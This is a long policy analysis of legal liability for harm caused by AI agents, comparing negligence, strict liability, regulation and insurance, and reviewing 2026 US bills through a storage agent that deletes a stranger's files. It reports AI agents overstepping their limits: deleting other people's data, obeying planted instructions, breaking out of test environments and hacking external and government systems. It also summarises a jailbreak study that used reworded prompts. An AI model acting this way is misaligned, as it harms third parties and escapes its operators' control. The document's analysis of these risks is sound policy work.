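AI systems sometimes make mistakes that people never would. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following a long bus with a joint in the middle. It tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it. A human standard is easy to apply here, because any attentive driver would have seen the whole bus. It also works for an AI agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a document, because an employee who found a note telling them to erase a neighbour's files would ask somebody first.

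Comparing an AI system to a person is less useful when a person would have failed too. Suppose an AI agent can check 10,000 folders against a list of their owners in one second. No technician has time to do that by hand, so a developer could leave out the check and still meet the standard expected of a technician.

Mukherjee and Chang cite a partial answer from American negligence law, which requires people with unusual skills or knowledge to use them. A court could therefore imagine a technician with the agent's speed and information. But jurors have never met such a technician, so the test would lose the familiarity that made it attractive. An ordinary negligence claim would work better here, because a jury could ask whether the developer should have included the check. H 5224 would have left that claim available, but H 8052 might not.

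The defence for capabilities failures would protect a developer whose model missed a tumour that no competent radiologist would have spotted, which seems fair. But TechNet expects a lot of litigation over where such failures end and wrongful conduct begins. The drafting would make that worse because it requires the victim to prove that the conduct would have been wrongful in a person, and the developer to prove that it would not have been. It is unclear who wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

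### Using the agent's conduct as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang would keep the requirement of human fault and use the AI system to help prove it. Under their proposal, "Operational Agency", a court treats the goals the system's makers gave it as evidence of what they intended, its predictions and warnings as evidence of what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took. The court then draws a graph connecting the people, companies and AI systems involved, and gives more weight to the links that contributed more to the harm.

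The storage agent's records might show that training rewarded it for freeing space and hardly penalised it for deleting the wrong files. Its log might show that it had identified the folder as another customer's before deleting it. Together with the missing confirmation step, this evidence would make a strong negligence case without requiring the court to pretend that the agent was a person.

The evidence about goals needs some caution, because a model can learn something its makers never intended to reward. Mukherjee and Chang's approach to foresight is more doubtful. They would treat a developer as knowing about the risks described in its training data. For a large model, that data covers almost every danger people have written about, so almost every harm would become foreseeable. They also cite Cruise's investigation and recall after the crash as proof of what the company should have known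 beforehand. A warning that the agent logged before the deletion would be much better evidence, although relying on such warnings could encourage developers to log fewer.

Mukherjee and Chang would find nobody at fault if a reasonable developer could not have predicted the behaviour and no weak safeguard allowed it, so Operational Agency is not strict liability. They consider this necessary to protect developers who act in good faith. The 40 people who lose files despite the confirmation step would probably recover nothing from the developer, whereas H 5224 would have compensated those whose loss the firm could not have anticipated.

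## Behaviour-based or compliance-based accountability for general-purpose models

H 5224 would have made developers liable for some kinds of conduct by their models even if the developers had followed every applicable rule. This is behaviour-based accountability, in which a firm answers for what its system did, judged against a general standard of safety. SB 53 and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly create compliance-based accountability, in which a firm answers for whether it followed requirements written in advance. Both approaches have supporters, who disagree about which should be the main one.

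### The case for judging behaviour

Safety rules usually start from a known harm and prescribe a measure to prevent it. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2024) argues that this approach suits AI badly because the range of possible harms is so wide. The paper, which discusses a draft of the AI Act, proposes liability as the main tool, so that developers would have to know what data went into their systems and how to retrain them after something went wrong. This emphasis on data would not help much with the storage agent, whose fault may lie in what its training rewarded.

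A rule can instead require a product to pass a test, as cars must pass crash tests. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that passing means much less for an AI model. Engineers know which physical quantities determine the result of a crash, so they expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory of what determines a language model's answer. A good score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) therefore doesn't guarantee any limit on how often the model will misbehave in use.

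To demonstrate this, they took 160 dangerous requests from AIRBench, a benchmark that a model passes by refusing to help. They wrote each request in 20 ways, changing the wording or layout but not the meaning, and tested them all on 11 models. The safety score varied between versions by at least 5 percentage points for most models, and by as much as 20 for Mixtral 8x7B. Changing a few characters, for example from lower to upper case, could turn a refusal into instructions.

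The 11 models were fairly small ones that anybody can download, so the most capable models may be more consistent. Another AI model judged the 35,200 answers, and its mistakes could account for some of the variation. The comparison also makes crash tests look more reliable than they were, since early airbags killed some people in low-speed crashes. But the main argument doesn't depend on the exact figures, because testers could try a thousand wordings and report the worst result without knowing how the model would respond to the next one. Models can also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

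*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that a benchmark score describes only a component. (AUC is a common measure of a model's performance.) Accidents often come from the way components and people interact, even when every component meets its specification. Boeing, for example, argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to its pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people. Similarly, a general-purpose model that passes its developer's tests may be unsafe as part of another company's storage agent.

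Supporters of liability also point out that the developer knows more about its model than a regulator does. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, think even developers only weakly understand what each new model can do. But a developer at least has its own logs and test results, and having to pay for harm gives it a reason to use them.

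Suppose an engineer notices that the storage agent could move files to a bin and wait 30 days before erasing them. The bin would cost $50,000 a year and prevent $150,000 of the $200,000 in losses that remain despite the confirmation step. No regulator has thought of the bin, so no rule requires it, and a developer liable only for breaking rules would save $50,000 by leaving it out. If the developer had to pay for every wrongful deletion, it would add the bin without being required to, because doing so would save it a net $100,000.

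Negligence gives a weaker incentive in this case. Leaving out the bin would be careless, because the bin costs less than the harm it prevents. But the victim has to identify the missing precaution, and the only people who have thought of it may work for the developer.

### The case for written rules

Written standards let developers know their duties before release and impose the same cost on their competitors. Advance notice matters most to small companies, which cannot afford a legal department to predict what courts will decide.

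Courts are also slow. The Key Largo crash happened in April 2019, and the jury did not reach its verdict on Tesla until August 2025. Developers replace a general-purpose model several times in six years. Lawsuits are also expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that victims receive. At that rate, someone who has lost a folder worth $5,000 may sensibly decide not to sue.

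The AI Frontiers commentary *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* argues that it is too early to rely heavily on tort law, because society has not settled what it expects of AI. Judges without technical expertise could shape the technology in ways nobody intended. State legislatures might not do better, since their bills use terms such as "reasonable protections" without an agreed meaning, and developers sell the same models in every state. The commentary calls for Congress to set clear, uniform rules.

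The argument about expertise is weaker than the one about uniformity. Courts already decide cases about medicines and aircraft with expert witnesses, and the commentary notes a shortage of qualified auditors, which would hamper a system of written rules too. Differences between state laws are a real burden, because a developer with one national product has to satisfy the strictest state. But federal rules would remove that burden completely only if they displaced state tort law, and then a stranger harmed by a model would have no claim over behaviour the federal rules didn't cover.

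Written rules can also produce paperwork instead of safety, a problem the commentary calls "accountability theatre". Kroll and colleagues find the same problem in past industrial disasters, where organisations carried out risk procedures as an end in themselves.

The best argument for acting before harm occurs is the risk of catastrophe. Damages can pay for lost client work, but they cannot bring back thousands of people, and the company responsible may not be able to afford the damages.

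### When regulation works better than liability

Economists usually approach this choice through a framework from Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Regulation becomes more attractive, compared with liability, when:

- the regulator knows more about the risk than the firm does;
- the firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause;
- the firm might cause harm without facing a lawsuit;
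- regulation costs less to administer.

A firm's inability to pay matters most for the largest AI risks. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion plans to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer cannot lose more than the $10 billion it has, so its expected loss is $100 million. It would gain from releasing the model if it expected to make more than $100 million in profit, even if the release's benefit to society was far less than $5 billion.

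*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) explains that a firm takes too little care when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause, though the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. For example, such a developer might skip safety work that would cost $80 million and halve the risk, even if the work would prevent more than $80 million in expected harm.

| | Without the safety work | With the safety work |
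|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Developer's expected cost under strict liability | $100 million | $130 million |
| Developer's expected cost under negligence | $100 million | $80 million |

Under strict liability, the developer saves $30 million by skipping work that would prevent $2.5 billion in expected harm. Under negligence, it would do the work, because a careful developer owes no damages. Ramakrishnan relies on this advantage of negligence to argue against strict liability for catastrophes. But if the safety work cost $200 million, the developer would skip it under either rule, even though the work would still cost far less than the harm it prevents.

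A regulator that knew about the safety work could require it. The expected harm would still be $2.5 billion, though, and a developer that had complied would have no financial reason to consider that harm. Shavell notes this weakness in safety regulation generally. The regulator would also need the power to refuse the release.

Developers can escape paying for small harms too, because victims may not discover what happened. If only one in ten people who lose a folder sues successfully, the developer pays a tenth of the harm. Courts could correct this by awarding ten times the loss, or $50,000 for a folder worth $5,000. But American courts normally reserve such awards for outrageous conduct, so a merely careless developer would not have to pay them.

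Shavell's framework assigns everyday accidents mainly to liability and serious dangers to health or the environment mainly to regulation. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same model might delete one user's folder and help another build a weapon. Classifying each harm is therefore easier than classifying the model. Liability suits a lost folder if the owner can find out what deleted it, and regulation suits a disaster that no company could pay for. Neither works very well for thousands of small losses that nobody traces to a model, unless written rules make the developer keep and share the evidence.

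### Dean Ball's argument for contracts

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in Hyperdimensional, would leave most of these questions to contracts. In his proposal, AI systems acting for the developer and its business customer would negotiate who pays for which harms. A florist might get generous protection and a hospital much less, because mistakes there are more dangerous. Developers would receive a shield against tort claims in return for taking part. Ball compares litigation to a casino and thinks customers would be better off with guaranteed compensation.

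This is a reasonable way to divide a loss between two businesses, which know what they are buying and can insure against it. But the stranger has no contract with either of them. Ball suggests that the contract could also compensate third parties, but then the developer and its customer would be bargaining over someone else's loss. They might agree on $100 per deleted folder, and the shield would prevent the owner from claiming the other $4,900.

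A reader makes this objection in a comment below Ball's essay, adding that the terms a bystander would accept depend on what tort law would award without a contract. Legislators could set a minimum payment, but it would be simpler to keep the bystander's claim in tort and let the contract decide whether the developer or its customer ultimately pays.

Ball concedes that his system would not work for catastrophes, such as a pandemic started by accident during research with an AI scientist. He argues that liability does little to prevent them either, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. For these risks he suggests technical standards or collective insurance.

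### How models differ from cars

NHTSA can judge how a car behaves without a standard for that behaviour, but it has advantages that a regulator of AI models would lack. A car has a single task, and a large body of traffic law describes how to do it properly. Crashes are fairly easy to count, and the maker of driving software can usually update it. A general-purpose model has no single task, no equivalent of traffic law and no reliable count of accidents, and its developer can update it only while hosting it.

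The lack of a single task is the hardest to make up for. A regulator can decide whether a car is safe to drive, but it cannot decide whether a model is safe without specifying the use. It would have to examine one use at a time, such as storage agents or companion chatbots, and a company other than the model's developer often chose that use. Percy and d'Avila Garcez would therefore organise accountability around the supply chain, with each company answerable for its own contribution. This works when the contributions are separable, but if a model is slightly too prone to deleting files and the company that built the agent gave it slightly too much access, each company can plausibly say that its own part was harmless.

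Published behaviour specifications could serve as a standard for judging a model's conduct, partly as traffic law does for drivers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave, and an outsider can compare a model's conduct with them. But the developer writes the specification, not a legislature, so it can leave out anything its model does badly. A statute could at least require every specification to cover a few subjects, including irreversible actions and other people's property. For conduct that no specification covers, a regulator could apply the law that governs people, as Rhode Island's bills would have done.

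For general-purpose models, incident reports could take the place of crash counts. Percy and d'Avila Garcez want developers, users and independent bodies to keep monitoring models after release. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that systems often perform well in controlled tests and then behave unpredictably in real use. Reporting would be harder to enforce than it is for cars, because a crash leaves a damaged car, while a user whose folder was deleted by an AI system may think she deleted it herself.

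The duty to report would also need a definition that includes behaviour nobody predicted. It could, for example, cover any unapproved deletion, payment or publication that affected someone other than the user. Many of the reports would be trivial, but the alternative, a list of known failures, would miss new ones.

A regulator also needs to know how much people use a model. Two hundred wrongful deletions would be alarming in 20,000 tasks but much less so in 2 million. Logs could show the total number of tasks and whether a careless instruction caused a particular deletion. But they also contain users' private documents and conversations, and some business customers insist that the developer keep no logs. Developers could routinely report only counts, and the regulator could see full logs when it investigates an incident. The developer would still have to keep the logs long enough for someone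 to notice the harm.

A hosted model is easier to recall than a car. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of its release, after users complained that the chatbot had become excessively flattering. OpenAI's behaviour specification already barred its models from flattering users, and the company acted without an order from a regulator.

Withdrawing an entire model can do more damage, because thousands of other companies' products may depend on it. A regulator would usually do better to start with a narrower remedy, such as removing the storage agent's ability to delete files. Similarly, Waymo took its taxis off freeways after a software update failed to keep them out of closed lanes.

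### Models that anyone can download

Most of these substitutes fail for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anybody can run them. The developer has no logs of what people do with their copies and cannot update or withdraw them. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. A regulator could order websites to stop offering the model, but nobody has a list of the people who already have it, as with the replacement airbag inflators.

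A developer that discovers a danger after publishing a model's weights can do little except warn people, so the decision to publish matters much more than the decision to release a hosted model. Written rules have a clear advantage here because they can apply before publication. A regulator could require the developer to test beforehand what the model can do without its safeguards, since somebody is likely to remove them.

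General duties could still apply to companies that run open-weight models for customers. These companies control their own copies, so they can keep logs, restrict permissions and end the service, and people who aren't their customers could sue them like any other provider. Liability may work less well against individuals who run a model at home. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, point out that people who misuse AI may have too little money to pay damages, and that the prospect of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter terrorists.

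Making the original developer pay for all harm done with copies of an open-weight model would give victims somebody to sue, but it might also end open publication. That would be a loss because outside researchers can examine an open-weight model, and a hospital can keep using the exact version it has tested, whereas a hosted model may change without much notice. A narrower duty would make the developer liable only for dangers that reasonable testing would have revealed before publication, including those that appear after predictable kinds of retraining.

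### Combining rules with general duties

A second paper from the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that combining liability with regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, because each can make up for some of the other's failures. Regulators lack perfect information, while firms that cause harm may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay.

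The simplest combination is a set of minimum rules with a general duty of care on top. The rules would be most useful for things such as testing, keeping logs and reporting incidents, which don't require anyone to predict a model's behaviour. Victims and courts could use those records to decide whether the developer had been careful. In the case of the deleted folder, a rule on logs might help the stranger more than a rule on deletion, and it would also help the victims of failures that nobody has seen yet.

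The main objection is that a developer would pay for compliance and still not know whether it had done enough. In the 2008 article, Shavell explains that uncertainty about how courts will judge care can lead firms to take excessive precautions, which for a chatbot might mean refusing useful requests. A safe harbour would remove the uncertainty, but people harmed by dangers the rules missed would bear the loss. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty with less harm to them by publishing examples of adequate precautions for common situations, which courts could consider without having to follow.

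Compulsory insurance can cover damages that a developer is unable to pay. Weil and colleagues recommend it for certain uses of AI, along with strict liability for some harms. Insurers could charge careful developers lower premiums, as they do for safe drivers.

The developer in the $500 billion example would never buy full insurance voluntarily, because 98% of the fair premium of $5 billion would cover losses that it would otherwise leave to its victims. If the law required this insurance, the developer would have to take the whole risk into account, since it would release the model only if it expected to earn more than the premium.

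The main objection to compulsory insurance is that it can make firms less careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe a firm's precautions and to weaken it when they cannot. In the second case, the firm pays the same premium however it behaves and no longer risks its own assets. An insurer could easily check whether a storage agent has a confirmation step, but would find it much harder to judge the quality of a developer's safety research.

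Insurers are also unlikely to offer $500 billion of cover. The American nuclear industry, whose collective insurance Ball mentions as a possible model, has about $16 billion available for a major accident, roughly 3% of the loss in the example. A pool for AI would have fewer members, because only a few companies develop the most capable models. Requiring developers to hold enough assets to pay for a disaster themselves would exclude all but a handful of giant technology companies.

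To address catastrophes that nobody can insure against, Weil and colleagues want courts to award larger punitive damages, and they expect some liability to arise from near misses. A developer would then still have money when it had to pay for taking the risk. But a jury would have to estimate how close a model had come to a disaster that never happened.

A recall power would let a regulator act on dangerous behaviour that no rule mentions, without waiting for a lawsuit. The EU's AI Act already gives the Commission a similar power. It can tell the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and it is unclear whether it would use them against a developer that had met all its written duties.

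An American version could copy the rules for cars. The main objection is that the "unreasonable risk" test in those rules would give officials a lot of discretion over a product used by millions of people. Unlike officials who regulate truck wheels, those who can withdraw a chatbot for giving dangerous medical advice may be tempted to withdraw one for expressing political opinions.

Congress could reduce this danger by limiting the power to cases of physical injury, damage to property or data, and intrusion into other people's computers. The storage agent would clearly fall within those limits. A chatbot that encouraged a suicide would too, but a court would still have to decide whether the First Amendment allowed a recall based on what the chatbot had said.

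## Bills in the US Congress on liability for AI conduct

A federal power to recall AI models would need a new statute, and so would a nationwide right to compensation for harm the models do. Members of Congress have proposed several bills on liability, but none had become law by early December 2026. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

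### Lawsuits instead of new rules

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration argued that liability would make AI safer than new rules would. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety depends on making sure "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". According to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), President Trump also thinks the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, without specifying what would happen if they didn't.

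But a "light-touch" policy framework from earlier in the year, apparently also the White House's, opposed holding developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools, according to The Fulcrum. The two positions are compatible if developers are liable for their agents' own mistakes but not for misuse. The White House would then support the stranger after an ordinary deletion, but not if a business rival had planted the instruction.

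The administration has used other measures besides lawsuits. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the task force told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

Lawsuits can make developers careful only if existing law makes them liable, and several experts doubt that it always does. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He is right if the developer and the user both took reasonable care, but if either did not, the victim can already sue for negligence.

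Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that state tort law is flexible enough to apply to new technology. He nevertheless urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence law is adequate when reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

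### The incidents that sponsors cite

Most of the incidents behind the 2026 bills became public because the companies disclosed them. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". That matches OpenAI's account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Nextgov, a news site about government technology, reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website. Anthropic disclosed its models' unintended actions on government sites, including the false police tip, on 9 October.

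Several of these incidents happened during tests or internal use. A bill that covered only products on sale would miss them.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the most detailed bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, on 29 September 2025. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and appears to have gone no further. The bill predates the hacking incidents, and its findings cite the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots.

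The Act would classify every AI system as a product, which would settle a question that American courts are still deciding app by app. A developer would be liable if it caused harm in any of four ways:

- it failed to take reasonable care over the design;
- it failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings;
- the system did not live up to an express promise;
- the system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when somebody used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

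Its definition of "design" includes the choice of training data, training, testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. The stranger would therefore not have to identify an engineer who decided the agent should treat a neighbour's folder as spare space. The developer might reply that the definition refers to the "usual result" of development, and that one wrongful deletion in 10,000 tasks is not usual. The stranger has the better argument, because every copy of the agent has the same tendency.

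To prove a careless design, the stranger would normally have to propose a safer one, such as one with the confirmation step. The Act makes an exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, but the law firm Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that it does not define the term. The Act also adopts the malfunction doctrine, so a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened.

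The 40 people who lose files despite the confirmation step would have to rely on the fourth ground, which applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care". Its wording comes from section 402A of the old Restatement, so they could rely on what ordinary consumers expect. But the clause that requires a safer design is muddled. It refers to the ground about reasonable care but uses the fourth ground's words, "unreasonably dangerous", so a developer would argue that the 40 must propose a safer design too.

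The Act covers an unusually wide range of losses. Harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so the stranger could claim the lost client fees without showing that erased data is damaged property. It also includes some emotional distress, so the stranger might also be able to claim for the photographs. But this broad definition removes the usual limit on claims for purely financial loss. If an agent took a payment network offline, its developer could owe money to every self-employed trader who lost a sale.

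If the stranger ran the business through a company, however, the company might have no claim for its own losses. The Act provides for liability for harm to a "business or consumer", but its section on lawsuits lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general.

The firm that told the agent to free some storage counts as a deployer because it operated the agent for its own use. It would normally be liable only if it had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the court could make the firm pay in the developer's place. A small firm that had bought its agent from a failed start-up could therefore owe the stranger $5,000 without having done anything wrong. It could try to recover the money from the start-up, but the start-up would have no money to pay it.

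The Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks this raises concerns about fairness and due process. The concern is modest for careless developers, who already owed a duty of care. It is more serious for strict liability and financial losses, because a developer could not have bought insurance in 2025 against a rule that did not exist.

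### Three proposals about agents

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, announced a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents in autumn 2026. Reports from 1 October conflict on whether they had introduced it. Roll Call described the bill as upcoming, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had introduced it.

Hawley described a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would subject both to criminal penalties for hacking. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The difference matters because recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that never tested whether its model could hack might have been careless but not reckless.

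The bill would probably not help the stranger under either standard. The server's permissions allowed the deletion, so the agent did not break in. If the agent had guessed another customer's password to find more files to delete, the stranger would have a much better case.

On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The bill appears to still be a draft.

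The CLAIM Act is the closest match to the stranger's case. All 200 victims could claim under it, including the 40 whose loss reasonable care would not have prevented. Rhode Island's S0358 would also have let such victims claim, but only for conduct that would be wrongful in a person. The CLAIM Act needs a similar limit, because an agent that buys the last ticket to a concert harms the next person in the queue, and nobody should have to pay for that. The word "misconduct" in the Act's title suggests that Trahan intends one.

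Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from developers of the most advanced models, set civil penalties for violations, and give the government emergency power to stop a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues report that it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

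A rule about unintended actions avoids the main weakness of the hacking statute, which requires the victim to prove that somebody meant to do harm. Nobody intended the agent to delete the stranger's folder, so the model's developer would probably have to pay if the agent ran on one of the most advanced models. The case of the planted instruction is harder because the rival intended the deletion, but the developer and its customer did not. The result would depend on whose intention counts.

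Hashim and colleagues name two other serious bills on advanced AI, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Like the SAFE AI Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. Neither power would compensate people for harm a model had caused.

### A duty of care owed to the government

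In September 2026 Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) were negotiating a bill with a "duty of care" for AI developers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that companies with the most capable models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe release, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

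Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that companies had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. The phrase "reasonable steps" comes from negligence law, but under this duty a company would apparently answer to an official instead of to the people it put at risk, and that official would have little interest in a harm as small as one deleted folder. Victims of a catastrophe might still cite a breach of the duty as evidence of negligence in a state court.

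The senators had published no text by mid-September. Their bill was not among the three that Hashim and colleagues considered serious in December.

The Trump America AI Act, a Republican discussion draft from March 2026, used the phrase more broadly. It would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Deleting a neighbour's folder is foreseeable, so the stranger would have a good argument that the developer broke this duty, though the firm could have broken it too.

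Anthropic circulated a narrower alternative, which Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that independent evaluators would assess developers for catastrophic risk but could certify themselves as qualified. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim thinks the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, but praises its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. In response to the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the wording on state laws.

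Hashim mentions no new right to compensation when describing Anthropic's draft. A stranger harmed by an AI system would have only an ordinary negligence claim. The draft probably wouldn't block that claim, because it is meant to override state laws specifically about frontier AI.

At least one bill would reduce liability. The RISE Act (text at congress.wiki) would protect a developer from claims over its product's errors when a professional uses the product to serve a client. The developer would have to publish the product's known limitations and keep that information up to date, and it would lose the protection if it had been reckless. The bill would not affect the stranger's claim, because a firm clearing out its own storage is not serving a client. A patient harmed by a doctor's AI system, however, might be able to sue only the doctor.

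### The proposals compared

A dash marks a detail that remains unconfirmed.

| Proposal and status | Who is liable, and to whom | For what | Standard of fault | Defences | State law | Who pays for the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (in committee) | Developers, sometimes deployers, to individuals | Unsafe design, poor warnings, broken promises, dangerous defects | Reasonable care, or strict liability for a dangerous defect | Unforeseen modification; obvious danger in warning claims | Survives unless it conflicts; can be stronger | Developer, or the firm if the developer cannot pay |
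| Hawley–Murphy bill (reports conflict) | Developers and users | Hacking by agents | Recklessness or lack of reasonable limits | – | – | Probably nobody |
| CLAIM Act (discussion draft) | Developers, to third parties | Harm done by their agents | Strict | Reasonable care is no defence | – | Developer |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developers of advanced models, to third parties | Unintended actions by models | – | – | Stronger state laws survive | Developer, if the model is advanced enough |
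| Senate duty of care (no text by mid-September) | Developers of advanced models, apparently to the government | Failure to guard against catastrophe | Reasonable steps | Court challenge to a blocked release | Overrides state AI laws | Nobody |
| Anthropic's draft (under revision) | Developers of advanced models, to the government | Catastrophic risk | The government must prove the risk | Harm from blocking the model | Overrides state laws on frontier AI | Nobody |

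"Nobody" means that the proposal itself would give the stranger no claim. State negligence law might still do so.

### Objections and replies

The AI LEAD Act would expose developers of open-weight models to the greatest liability risk. Its definition of a developer covers anyone who designs or codes an AI system for others to use, with no exception for free software. A developer can avoid strict liability for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification, but only if it neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. This defence would often fail for open-weight developers, because they publish weights so that others can retrain them.

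The sponsors answer only in general terms. The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, says the bill does not prescribe how companies must develop their systems. That is a fair reply for a company that controls its product, but it does not help a hobbyist who has no control over thousands of copies of a model. A model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute (2026) is more careful, as it would make open-weight developers strictly liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, and only for five years after release.

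Small firms could object that the AI LEAD Act has no size threshold and could make them pay for an insolvent developer's mistakes. Under the bill, the court must dismiss a blameless deployer from the case when the developer is in court and able to pay. This protects the customers of large developers better than those of start-ups, so it could discourage firms from buying from start-ups. The rule could also discourage them from using a foreign open-weight model, because the developer would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits but might still not pay.

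Some Republican senators fear that new rules would help China. At the September hearing, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to compete. Durbin replied that companies should "keep innovating, but do it responsibly" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Supporters of liability for hacking argue that it would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The concern about China has some force for developers competing abroad, but it is weaker within the United States because the AI LEAD Act would apply to Chinese developers as well.

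The remaining dispute is about overlap with state law. The AI LEAD Act's findings say it would give developers more certainty, but it would add a federal claim and leave most state claims in place, so developers would still have to follow the strictest state's law. Jacobs defends this approach in the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026).

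This view has gained support. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, but the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. It matters more to the stranger whether ordinary tort claims survive, because they could not have used SB 53 to recover the cost of the folder.
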